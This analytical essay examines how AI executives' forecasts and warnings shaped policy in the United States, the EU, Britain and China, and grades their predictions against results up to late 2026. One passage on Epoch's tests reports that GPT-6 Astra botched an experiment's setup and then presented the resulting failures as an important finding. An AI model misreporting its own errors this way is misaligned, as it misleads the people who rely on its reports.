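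Executives' promises seem to have achieved more with the Trump administration than their warnings. After Altman and others talked about AGI and beating China, the companies got faster permits, more government business and help against state laws, though these requests fitted what Trump already wanted. After they warned of catastrophe, they got only a voluntary agreement. Promises of AGI did not get them a crash programme, or public money on anything like the scale of the Manhattan Project. Warnings had been more effective in 2023, when Biden's officials were already worried about AI and were willing to make companies report on their models. What a government already wants probably matters more than whether executives make promises or give warnings.

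The industry's political spending also made its warnings less credible. Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped to start Leading the Future, and he and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Trump. If Trump heard Altman ask for restraint, he could reasonably have concluded from Brockman's spending that the company wasn't serious.

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The plan would not depend on Trump's enthusiasm. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. This is much more cautious than telling a president-elect that AGI would arrive during his term, though Altman has combined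 promises with warnings for most of his career.

Such limits need something that everyone can measure, as nuclear inspectors measure uranium. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's scores and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily manipulate it. He also thought that limits based on perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, because this can make a model more capable without improving its perplexity.

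The companies may need the government's help even if they can agree on a measure, because an agreement between competitors to hold back their best products could break antitrust law. The Federal Trade Commission, which Ferguson chairs, helps enforce that law.

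## Executives' claims in Europe and Britain, and what China's plans say

American executives' forecasts have reached European leaders too. On 20 May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave a speech about the European Union's budget. She said the officials who negotiated the current budget had thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said. When a campaign group asked for the evidence, the Commission had to disclose its sources, and it named the heads of three American companies.

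### How "some expect" became "we expect"

Eighteen months earlier, von der Leyen had been far less certain. In her *Remarks of President von der Leyen at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit* (2023), she said "I do not know how close we are to machines that can reason". She added that some people expected them within five years and others did not. She also compared AI with atomic energy, which had led to both power stations and the bomb. From this she concluded that governments need independent scientists who are free to point out dangers.

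In February 2025 she repeated a more definite forecast but attributed it to others. Her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, given in Paris, includes the line "Some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time." The wording in May was so similar that her staff probably reused the line, but they changed "some expect" to "we expect", which presented the forecast as the Commission's own.

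The forecast was a minor part of the May speech, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025). Von der Leyen wanted a more flexible budget, because 90 per cent of the current one was committed from the start and she could reallocate less than 4 per cent. She gave AI as one example of how fast the world changes, followed by storms, floods and heatwaves.

### What the Commission disclosed

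The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, used the EU's rules on access to documents to ask what the statement was based on. Combs (2025), in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, reports that the Commission eventually supplied the sources and quotations behind the statement, including remarks by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

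According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the Commission took about three months to reply and named Yoshua Bengio as a source alongside the three executives. Bengio, a Montreal professor who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, has warned for years about the dangers of AI. The ICCL and the scientists who later protested mentioned only the executives. The executives had an obvious interest in being believed, but Bengio had no product to sell, so the Italian report, if right, weakens the charge that the Commission relied on marketing alone.

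This is better evidence that executives' claims reached policymakers than exists for almost any American decision. The timing and the forecast date also fit, since Anthropic had told the White House that March to expect systems as able as Nobel Prize winners by late 2026 or early 2027. But the disclosure may not show what von der Leyen's speechwriters read. The ICCL found that at least one link in the reply had come from ChatGPT, and it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. According to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*, a spokesperson answered that staff use AI in their daily work but "there is always human oversight". Officials may have looked for supporting quotations only after the request arrived. Even so, the Paris speech shows that someone on von der Leyen's staff had picked up the forecast by February.

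The contrast between 2050 and "next year" is also less striking than it sounds. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI experts gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. That is much harder than approaching human reasoning. If the Commission's older date came from surveys like this, von der Leyen was comparing executives' forecasts with researchers' forecasts of a harder achievement.

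### The scientists' letter

On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter asking von der Leyen to retract the statement. On the first day, 73 people from Europe, Britain and North America signed it, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025), and more than 200 had signed within a week. Their fields included computer science, cognitive science, psychology and sociology (CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*). The signatories also wanted the Commission to check companies' marketing claims carefully and seek impartial scientific evidence.

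The Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reproduces the opening of the letter, in which the signatories dismiss the executives' remarks as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". They contrast these remarks with "empirical evidence and formal proof". Nobody can offer formal proof of a forecast, so they asked too much there. Having an interest in a claim also doesn't make it false, and the heads of AI companies had seen models that the signatories had not. The complaint about procedure is much stronger. Von der Leyen had said at Bletchley that an independent scientific community was essential, and the Commission already had a standing source of independent advice, the Scientific Advice Mechanism. It had delivered advice on the use of AI in research only a year before the speech, as acatech's *We need A new European institute for AI in science* (2024) describes,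 and officials could have asked it about human-level AI.

The Commission did not withdraw the statement. According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a spokesperson said it was "not predicting human-level AI next year" and meant only that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, so plans had to stay flexible and prepare for different scenarios. That is a defensible reading of the word "approach", which commits a speaker to very little, but it is harder to reconcile with "we expect this to happen". The reply also casts doubt on whether the Commission ever believed the forecast in the way Altman or Amodei seem to.

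### Did any money depend on the forecast?

Two months after the speech, the Commission proposed a long-term budget of about €2 trillion for 2028 to 2034. Von der Leyen described the proposal as more flexible in her *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*. The plan would cut the number of programmes from 52 to 16 and leave some of the money without a fixed purpose. But the case for flexibility would have been just as good without the sentence about AI, because she had plenty of other reasons to want it. Euronews (2025) reports that she pointed to a run of crises, including sabotage of infrastructure and Donald Trump's tariffs, and that she had already had to ask the EU's 27 leaders for extra money halfway through the current budget.

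The budget's dates support the same conclusion. A government that really expected machines to approach human reasoning in 2026 would have wanted emergency measures that year, but this budget doesn't start until 2028.

In Paris, von der Leyen mentioned the forecast at the start of the speech in which she announced InvestAI, a plan to add €50 billion to the €150 billion that companies and investors had pledged. Part of this would go to "gigafactories", computing centres big enough to train very large models. In April 2025 the Commission published its AI Continent plan. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) quotes the plan's statement that the next generation of models is "expected to unlock a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence". Shrishak and Birhane argue that speculation has become policy. Kris Shrishak works for the ICCL, Abeba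 Birhane studies AI at Trinity College Dublin, and both were behind the open letter.

They are right that the idea of AGI got into an official plan, and the budget speech can't have put it there, since the plan came out a month earlier. But it is doubtful that the idea changed how much money was committed. Gigafactories make more sense to someone who expects AGI, but Europe had other reasons to build them. Trump had announced the $500 billion Stargate project three weeks before the Paris summit, and European governments were uneasy about renting their computing power from American companies. Von der Leyen told the summit that Europe should focus on getting AI into its industries, which doesn't require AGI.

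Shrishak and Birhane also list costs that they blame on hype. The Commission's in-house chatbot, GPT@EC, will cost about €7 million over three years, and the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft nearly €200 million for cloud services between 2020 and 2024. Neither is good evidence for their argument, because the chatbot is a tool for office work and most of the cloud spending came before the forecasts in question. A better example is a speech by Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, about making Europe less dependent on foreign technology. He said that machines now surpass humans in intelligence and endorsed Huang, who runs the American company that sells Europe most of its AI chips.

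### Britain in 2023

Britain's government responded to executives' warnings in 2023. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in Downing Street. Their joint statement listed dangers ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". Six days later the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three executives signed it, though the first two signatories listed were academics, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

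The sentence compares AI with nuclear war only as a danger. It doesn't propose inspectors, a treaty or a state project, so people who disagreed about policy could easily sign it.

On 7 June, during a visit to Washington, Sunak announced that Britain would host the first international summit on AI safety. In a speech on 26 October he read out the sentence about extinction, as von der Leyen had done in the European Parliament that September, and announced an AI Safety Institute to test the most advanced models. He plainly knew of the warning when he announced the institute, and the two concern the same subject. The companies also helped to make the institute workable by offering the government early access to their models in June.

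Other things were pushing Sunak in the same direction. ChatGPT had made AI a subject of everyday conversation. In March, 1,100 technologists and researchers, including Elon Musk, had called for a six-month pause in developing powerful systems (Fortune, 2023). Hinton had left Google at the start of May to speak freely about the risks. The leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, had discussed AI in Hiroshima a few days before the Downing Street meeting. Britain also wanted an international role after leaving the EU, and it was home to DeepMind.

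The money also came before the meeting. In April the government had promised £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models, partly to build up Britain's own abilities. The taskforce shifted its focus towards safety over the summer and became the institute. The executives' warnings therefore can't explain the original funding, but they may help explain why its purpose changed. Academics were giving the same warnings at the same time, so there is no good way to separate their influence from that of the executives.

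Sunak responded to the warnings by setting up a research institute and holding a conference rather than passing a law. Neither placed much burden on the companies. In the October speech, he said that Britain would not rush to regulate and that people should not lose sleep over extinction.

The United States and China attended the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Both signed a declaration that the risks of AI are international and that countries should deal with them together.

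### What China's plans say about AGI

China's signature was awkward for anyone who believed that its government was racing to build AGI before America. This belief underlies much of the American policy of the past decade, including the call for a Manhattan Project, and it concerns intentions that governments have reasons to hide. Published plans are still the best place to start:

| Document | What it says about AGI | What it mainly sets out to do |
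|---|---|---|
| New Generation AI Development Plan, 2017 | Describes no project to build it | Make China a world leader in AI by 2030, with a core industry worth 1 trillion yuan |
| Politburo statement, April 2023 | Calls for attention to the development of general AI and to its risks | Guide economic policy |
| AI+ initiative, August 2025 | Doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence | Spread AI through industry and public services |
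| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" | Direct the economy from 2026 to 2030 |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Warns that AI may improve itself faster than people can foresee or control | Identify risks for those who write technical standards |

Transformer, which calls the AI+ initiative China's most comprehensive AI strategy, compares it with the Internet+ initiative of 2015, which was also meant to get a technology into ordinary businesses. The AI+ initiative's most urgent aims are to help the economy and to cope with an ageing population. In keeping with these aims, it targets 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and software agents by 2027. In the *People's Daily*, China's main economic planning agency likened AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which are all general-purpose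 technologies.

The Chinese term that translators render as AGI is closer in meaning to "general-purpose artificial intelligence". An official who uses it may mean a machine that equals people at everything, or just a model like ChatGPT that can handle many kinds of task. That makes the Politburo's statement hard to interpret, especially as it came five months after ChatGPT's release. The phrase in the Five-Year Plan is ambiguous too, although "explore development paths" is cautious on either reading.

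The Chinese government's actions are probably more informative than its published plans. A state that wanted to reach AGI first would need to gather its best chips in a few places, as General Groves gathered uranium. Transformer finds no concerted effort to do this. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has yet adopted the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race.

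### A "dangerous fiction"?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, makes the most forceful case against the race story in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He argues that China's government has different priorities and that many of the people telling the story gain from it. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of China racing America to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues allow that some of the people telling the story probably believe it, while others may be inflating the threat. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* also disputes the story and says that American companies are the ones racing.

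The best evidence against him comes from Chinese companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as only a step towards superintelligence. His company had promised 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, for AI and cloud computing over three years. Transformer plays down such ambitions by noting that Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But Zhipu is a small company, and Alibaba's budget is large, though not by the standards of its American rivals.

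Chinese models are also close behind American ones. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the gap has shrunk to two or three months, from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. An essay for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes Chinese developers as "doggedly in pursuit" and suggests they could follow quickly if Americans reached superintelligence.

China's government helps its companies in ways that would be useful for AGI. It has put well over $150 billion into the chip industry and told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, according to a Reuters report that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites. The travel advice is a mild form of the secrecy that Rendall and colleagues say is mostly missing. But a country cut off from foreign chips would also want its own for phones, cars and missiles, and it would try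 to protect valuable researchers whatever they worked on.

Chinese companies are competing to build AGI, and their government supports the AI industry generously, but there is no public evidence that the government has made reaching AGI first a national goal. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim holds up well if it is about the government and the goal of lasting dominance, though it would be wrong if it meant that nobody in China is trying to build AGI.

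A more difficult objection is that China may be holding back mainly for practical reasons. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that spreading AI through the economy suits China because it has strong industry and plenty of data from particular sectors. Chinese developers also have fewer advanced chips and less money, so they have little reason to bet everything on ever-larger models. If so, China might join a race as soon as it had the chips, and a supporter of American export controls could claim that the controls are preventing a race.

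Some Chinese scientists have intellectual reasons for a different approach. Zhu Songchun, who runs an institute for general AI in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think real AGI has to act in the physical world through something like a robot. A government that took their advice would spend more on robotics than on giant data centres, even if it had unlimited chips. It might still be trying to build AGI, but American analysts who count chips would miss the effort.

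### Does talk of a race fulfil itself?

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story dangerous because it could become self-fulfilling. When American leaders say that China is racing to dominate the world with AI and that America must win, Chinese leaders may conclude that America wants dominance for itself and start the crash programme the Americans had imagined.

There is some direct evidence that people in China have reacted to talk of an AI race. In July 2025 Samm Sacks, an American specialist on China's technology policy, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan, which begins by describing a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This reaction can be tied to a specific date and specific wording, but it comes from one unnamed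 person and concerns a debate about safety, so it doesn't show that anyone decided to speed up AI development.

Xiao Qian, who helps to run a centre for international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes the argument at greater length in *Beyond the AI Race*. She writes that race language makes speed the priority and leads each government to treat even the other's precautions as hostile. She also warns that if an AI system malfunctions and damages something abroad, a suspicious government may mistake the accident for an attack and have very little time to decide how to respond. Cold War planners faced a similar danger. Xiao is describing what could happen, though, and names no Chinese decision that resulted from American talk.

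Official Chinese responses have mostly been calls for cooperation. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects them, with dates:

- On 21 January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned the World Economic Forum in Davos against "reckless competition among countries".
- In July 2025, days after the American Action Plan came out, Premier Li Qiang told the Shanghai conference that countries should agree on a global framework for AI as soon as possible.
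- On 17 July 2026 President Xi Jinping told the same conference that countries must keep improving their measures against losing control of AI.

Ding spoke a little earlier on the day Trump announced Stargate, so he wasn't responding to it. His complaint fits the previous three years of chip controls at least as well as anything Americans had said about AGI. MIRI also campaigns for an international agreement to halt superintelligence development, and it went looking for encouraging quotations. A country that is behind always has a reason to recommend restraint. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic weapons, the Soviet Union proposed banning them while running its own crash programme to build them.

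China's later plans are a stricter test of the self-fulfilling argument. The AI+ initiative appeared a month after the Action Plan and left out AGI, but officials must have written most of it beforehand. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 came 16 months after the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan Project, so China had plenty of time to respond. The plan's single phrase about exploring general AI is a slight move in the direction the argument predicts, but rapid progress in AI and the ambitions of Chinese companies would explain it equally well. Altman reportedly told American officials about a Chinese AGI project in 2017, and no such project is visible after nine years of these claims.

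The evidence that American actions have changed Chinese policy is much better. Rhodium Group's *The real stakes of the AI race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American technology controls and China's responses provoke each other, possibly leading to a confrontation over Taiwan. In the summer of 2025, soon after Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China again, Chinese regulators summoned the company over suspicions that its chips contained hidden functions, which Nvidia denied. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2025) expected China to follow with bans on government purchases and a harder push for Chinese-made chips and software.

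Belief in a race may therefore be indirectly self-fulfilling. It helped produce the chip controls, which gave China a strong reason to build the industry it would need for a race. But the controls also had military and economic motives, so talk about AGI is only partly to blame.

### Talks between the two governments

Talk of a race has not stopped the American and Chinese governments from discussing cooperation on AI. They held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and President Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons, three days before the American commission published its call for a Manhattan Project.

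By spring 2026, the two governments were considering official talks again, the *Wall Street Journal* reported, and Trump was about to visit China. On 14 May, in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), Xiao urged the two sides to put safety on the agenda and complained that talk of "winning the AI race" now dominated American policy. She wanted them to start with modest steps, such as a way to contact each other about serious AI accidents and joint discussions of how to test models. Chinese and American experts had been meeting unofficially for several years to discuss such things, and in her experience they shared many fears.

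In Washington, talk of a race had made cooperation with China politically risky. When Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel with two Chinese scientists that April, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. The head of the American Edge Project, a lobby group funded by Meta, said that politicians who called for regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

Despite the progress at his summit with Xi, Trump turned down cooperation on AI safety that autumn. He had argued that slowing down would throw away America's lead. The evidence that the idea of a race discouraged Trump from cooperating is stronger than the evidence that it drove China to build AGI.

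## How accurate technology leaders' predictions have been

The European Commission took its forecast for 2026 partly from the heads of American AI companies, and 2026 is now almost over. Several other dates the executives predicted have already passed. If their forecasts were accurate, officials who listened to them were well informed, even if the executives also hoped to gain something.

### Predictions and results

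These predictions come from the speakers' own essays, posts, speeches and interviews. The third column gives the test each speaker named, if any.

| Who, when and where | Prediction | Test | Deadline | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, April 2019, Tesla event | "Over a million robotaxis on the road" | Teslas that carry passengers without a driver | 2020 | Wrong: Tesla had none in 2020 |
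| Musk, July 2020, *New York Times* interview | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in under five years | None given | July 2025 | Wrong |
| Dario Amodei, August 2023, Dwarkesh Patel's podcast | AI could be like "a generally well educated human" in two or three years | Talking to it for an hour or so | August 2026 | Probably right |
| Jensen Huang, March 2024, talk at Stanford | AI will do well on human tests within five years | Every test that people can list | March 2029 | Not yet due |
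| Sam Altman, September 2024, essay | Superintelligence is possible in "a few thousand days" | None given | 2030 or later | Not yet due |
| Amodei, October 2024, essay | Powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | None | Impossible to mark wrong |
| Musk, December 2024, post on X | AI is increasingly likely to surpass any single human by the end of 2025 | None given | End of 2025 | Wrong |
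| Altman, January 2025, blog post | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 | They materially change what companies produce | End of 2025 | Mostly wrong: agents wrote code but failed at most other jobs |
| Amodei, January 2025, Davos | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027 | As worded | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
| Demis Hassabis, January 2025, podcast | AGI is "probably three to five years away" | All the cognitive abilities people have | 2028 to 2030 | Not yet due |
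| Amodei, March 2025, Council on Foreign Relations | AI will write 90 per cent of code in three to six months | As worded | September 2025 | Wrong for the industry as a whole |
| Amodei, May 2025, interview with Axios | AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent in one to five years | The unemployment rate | May 2030 | Not yet due, and no large effect so far |
| Altman, June 2025, essay | Systems that can "figure out novel insights" will likely arrive in 2026 | As worded | End of 2026 | Right |

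Seven of these predictions can be judged so far. Two were right and five were wrong, all five because they gave too early a date. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an online scorecard from AI Forecast Ledger, shows a similar pattern. By August it had settled five forecasts and marked four as missed, including Musk's for 2025, Altman's about agents and Amodei's about code. The fifth, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, was correct. Famous predictions tend to be the boldest, so lists like these probably make executives look less accurate than they are.

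Marking forecasts as right or wrong also hides how wrong they were. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts with verdicts, marks as false Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60 per cent chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. Each of these mathematical problems carries a million-dollar reward. AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, less than a year after his deadline. A ministry that had planned around his forecast would have been far better prepared than one that assumed such a proof was decades away.

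Musk's predictions are less useful because he keeps postponing the date. In 2024 he expected AI to surpass any single human by the end of 2025. At Davos in January 2026 he said it might happen by the end of that year, and in 2027 at the latest. If he keeps making new predictions, one will probably be right eventually, but governments can't tell from them when that will be.

Some critics make the same complaint about Amodei, who said "two or three years" in both 2023 and 2025. But his 2025 prediction was for a much more capable system. In 2023 he meant a machine that seems well educated in conversation, and current chatbots can talk sensibly for an hour about almost anything. In 2025 he meant one that is better than almost everyone at almost everything.

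### Todd's comparison of forecasters

Executives can be wrong more often than not and still predict more accurately than other people. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared company leaders' forecasts with those of AI experts, the general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The comparison covers the previous 18 months and includes his own forecasts. Many of the numbers come from LEAP, a forecasting panel he had joined in August 2025.

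| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems | Todd, who was more optimistic than most: 32 per cent by the end of 2026 | 94 per cent by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems | Todd, well above the average: 23 per cent by the end of 2026 | 53 per cent by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task, in human working time, that AI completes 80 per cent of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
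| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4 per cent by the end of 2025 | 5.7 per cent |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving an open mathematics problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | 2026 |
| Effect on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: not large by now | Not large |

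Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it by less. For the most part, only company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly. He suggests that people would have forecast well if they had assumed that whatever leaders expected within six months would take six to 18 months.

Todd's correction is sensible but large, since it allows a predicted event to take up to three times as long as the speaker said. It would turn Hassabis's "three to five years" into three to 15 years. Todd offers it only for short-term claims, and nobody knows whether executives' longer forecasts are off by the same factor.

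Todd's ranking of the groups has some weaknesses too. The executives weren't answering LEAP's questions, so he had to compare their public remarks with other people's numerical estimates. AI also improved unusually fast in this period, which makes the people who give the earliest dates look best. Herbert Simon also gave early dates, but he was badly wrong because progress was slower. Todd has a personal interest, because critics accused him of believing company hype when he argued in March 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030. But he also lists his own mistakes, such as giving AI only a 7 per cent chance of its breakthrough in mathematics by the end of 2027.

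Todd could not score the claims that matter most to supporters of a crash programme. Most of the executives' AGI forecasts are for 2027 or later. And 18 months of test results and sales figures cannot show whether the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the others, or whether China is trying to build it first.

### Was "human reasoning" by 2026 right?

Von der Leyen did not say how to test her forecast that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026, so whether she was right depends on what kind of reasoning she meant.

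If she meant solving hard problems in mathematics, her forecast was too cautious. In late 2024 the best models solved 2 per cent of the FrontierMath benchmark, and OpenAI's o3, announced that December, solved about a quarter. By autumn 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 98 per cent of the benchmark's hardest section. FrontierMath's questions have known answers, but AI was also solving problems that nobody had solved before. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts reporting solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems, as Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Its model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. Hardly any mathematician could do that across so many areas. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November.

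Results are less favourable for paid remote work. The Remote Labor Index, a test from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, uses real freelance projects such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. According to Scale AI, the test has 240 projects from 23 fields, and a typical project took a professional about 11.5 hours and paid $200. An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the professional, and human judges compare their work. The score is the share of projects on which the judges rate the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

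When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. Two weeks later scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw her statement, and on this measure they had a good case. By the following summer the best score was 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of that increase came from better ways of running the models, as the testers had added a second AI agent that criticised the first one's work and sent it back for changes. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2, about twice that of the next best models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, takes this as proof that the model can handle tasks that were previously impossible.

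Fable 5.2 matched professionals on about two in five of the 240 projects, so it has arguably approached human ability but not reached it. A client who used it for all 240 would get worse work than a person's on about 140 of them. Von der Leyen's forecast was therefore reasonable if she meant "approach" literally, but wrong if taken to mean that machines would be as good as people.

Doing research without help is even harder for AI models. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October version of the test in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models tried 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to writing short research articles. Epoch graded the results against the standard it expects of employees, and would hand over a task only if a model met every requirement.

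Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models each met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Some of the models' mistakes were serious. In a trial experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about those models' abilities, though a careful research assistant would probably have noticed something wrong.

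Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met its standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. But in research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

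By this definition, von der Leyen's forecast was wrong, though perhaps not by much. Epoch's standard is strict, since managers also send back many drafts by human researchers. Hong and her colleagues say they dropped one task, making a basic chart, because AI could usually do it at the first attempt. That is a fair way to test what remains difficult, but the results leave out work that AI could already do.

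The results differ so much partly because computers can check many mathematical answers, so developers can train a model on huge numbers of problems and reward it for correct solutions. Computers can't check in the same way whether a client will like an advertisement or whether a research question is worth asking. Models are uneven even in technical work. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's index of mathematical ability but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who tests new models, has called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" because of this unevenness.

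A European official planning a budget would have cared most about the remote-work result, since jobs and tax revenue depend on what AI can do for paying customers. The mathematical breakthroughs were more spectacular but much less relevant to the budget.

### Why interested people can be right

The heads of AI companies have several reasons to predict that AGI is near. Fortune (2025) notes that such forecasts help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing and energy supplies. They also help with recruiting, because ambitious researchers want to work where they expect breakthroughs. And they can help a company shape regulation, as Anthropic tried to do with its early date.

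An executive who stands to gain from a forecast may still be right, and can benefit from describing unreleased models accurately. A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. If Altman persuades investors that AGI is close, they pay for more chips, and more chips produce better models.

Some executives and their colleagues held these beliefs before they had much to gain from them. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, wrote on his blog in 2011 that his average date for human-level AI was 2028. DeepMind was then a small start-up, and Google didn't buy it until 2014. Hassabis has said that the founders expected AGI to take about twenty years from 2010, which fits his current forecast. This is good evidence that they were sincere. But people who expect AGI soon are more likely to start an AI company, so asking only the heads of such companies will produce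 early dates even if all of them are honest.

The forecast dates also changed as new evidence appeared. In autumn 2024 Hassabis thought AGI could come in as little as ten years. By January, after o3 had publicly made a sudden jump on FrontierMath, he said three to five. Two months later he returned to five to ten years. An executive who cared only about impressing investors would be unlikely to lengthen his forecast, although changing it so much in half a year suggests that he was far from certain.

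OpenAI once had an unusually direct financial reason to exaggerate its progress. Its contract with Microsoft gave Microsoft no rights to anything that OpenAI's board declared to be AGI. The board did not declare AGI before the companies renegotiated in October 2025, perhaps out of honesty or perhaps to avoid a lawsuit from its largest investor.

Sceptics have interests too. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told reporters in early 2025 that simply making language models larger would not lead to human-level AI, and later that year he left to start a company based on a different approach. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, who invests in AI, correctly predicted the breakthroughs in mathematics, though the critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus has been right about other things, including his prediction that no single AI system would manage more than four of a list of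 demanding tasks by the end of 2025.

People who gain from early dates tend to give dates that are too early, and all five wrong predictions in the table fit that pattern. A forecaster's financial interest therefore suggests the likely direction of an error, though it is a poor guide to whether a particular forecast is true.

### What governments could have used instead

An official who distrusted executives in early 2025 would probably have turned to surveys of researchers. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* compared Amodei's and Musk's forecasts with experts' slower ones. The researchers had no financial interest in promoting a company, but their median forecast for mathematics was wrong by almost thirty years, a far bigger error than any in the table.

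Survey results also depend heavily on the wording of the question. In the 2023 survey of AI experts, respondents gave unaided machines an even chance of outperforming people at every possible task by 2047. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave an even chance by 2116. The Commission could have quoted either date, although they are 69 years apart and the two achievements sound almost the same.

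Even a sound forecast can mislead officials who apply it to a different question. Fortune cites a survey in which over three-quarters of AI researchers doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. They may turn out to be right. But an official who read the survey as a sign that progress would slow down would have been surprised, because companies were also training models by trial and error, giving them more computing time for each problem and letting them use software tools.

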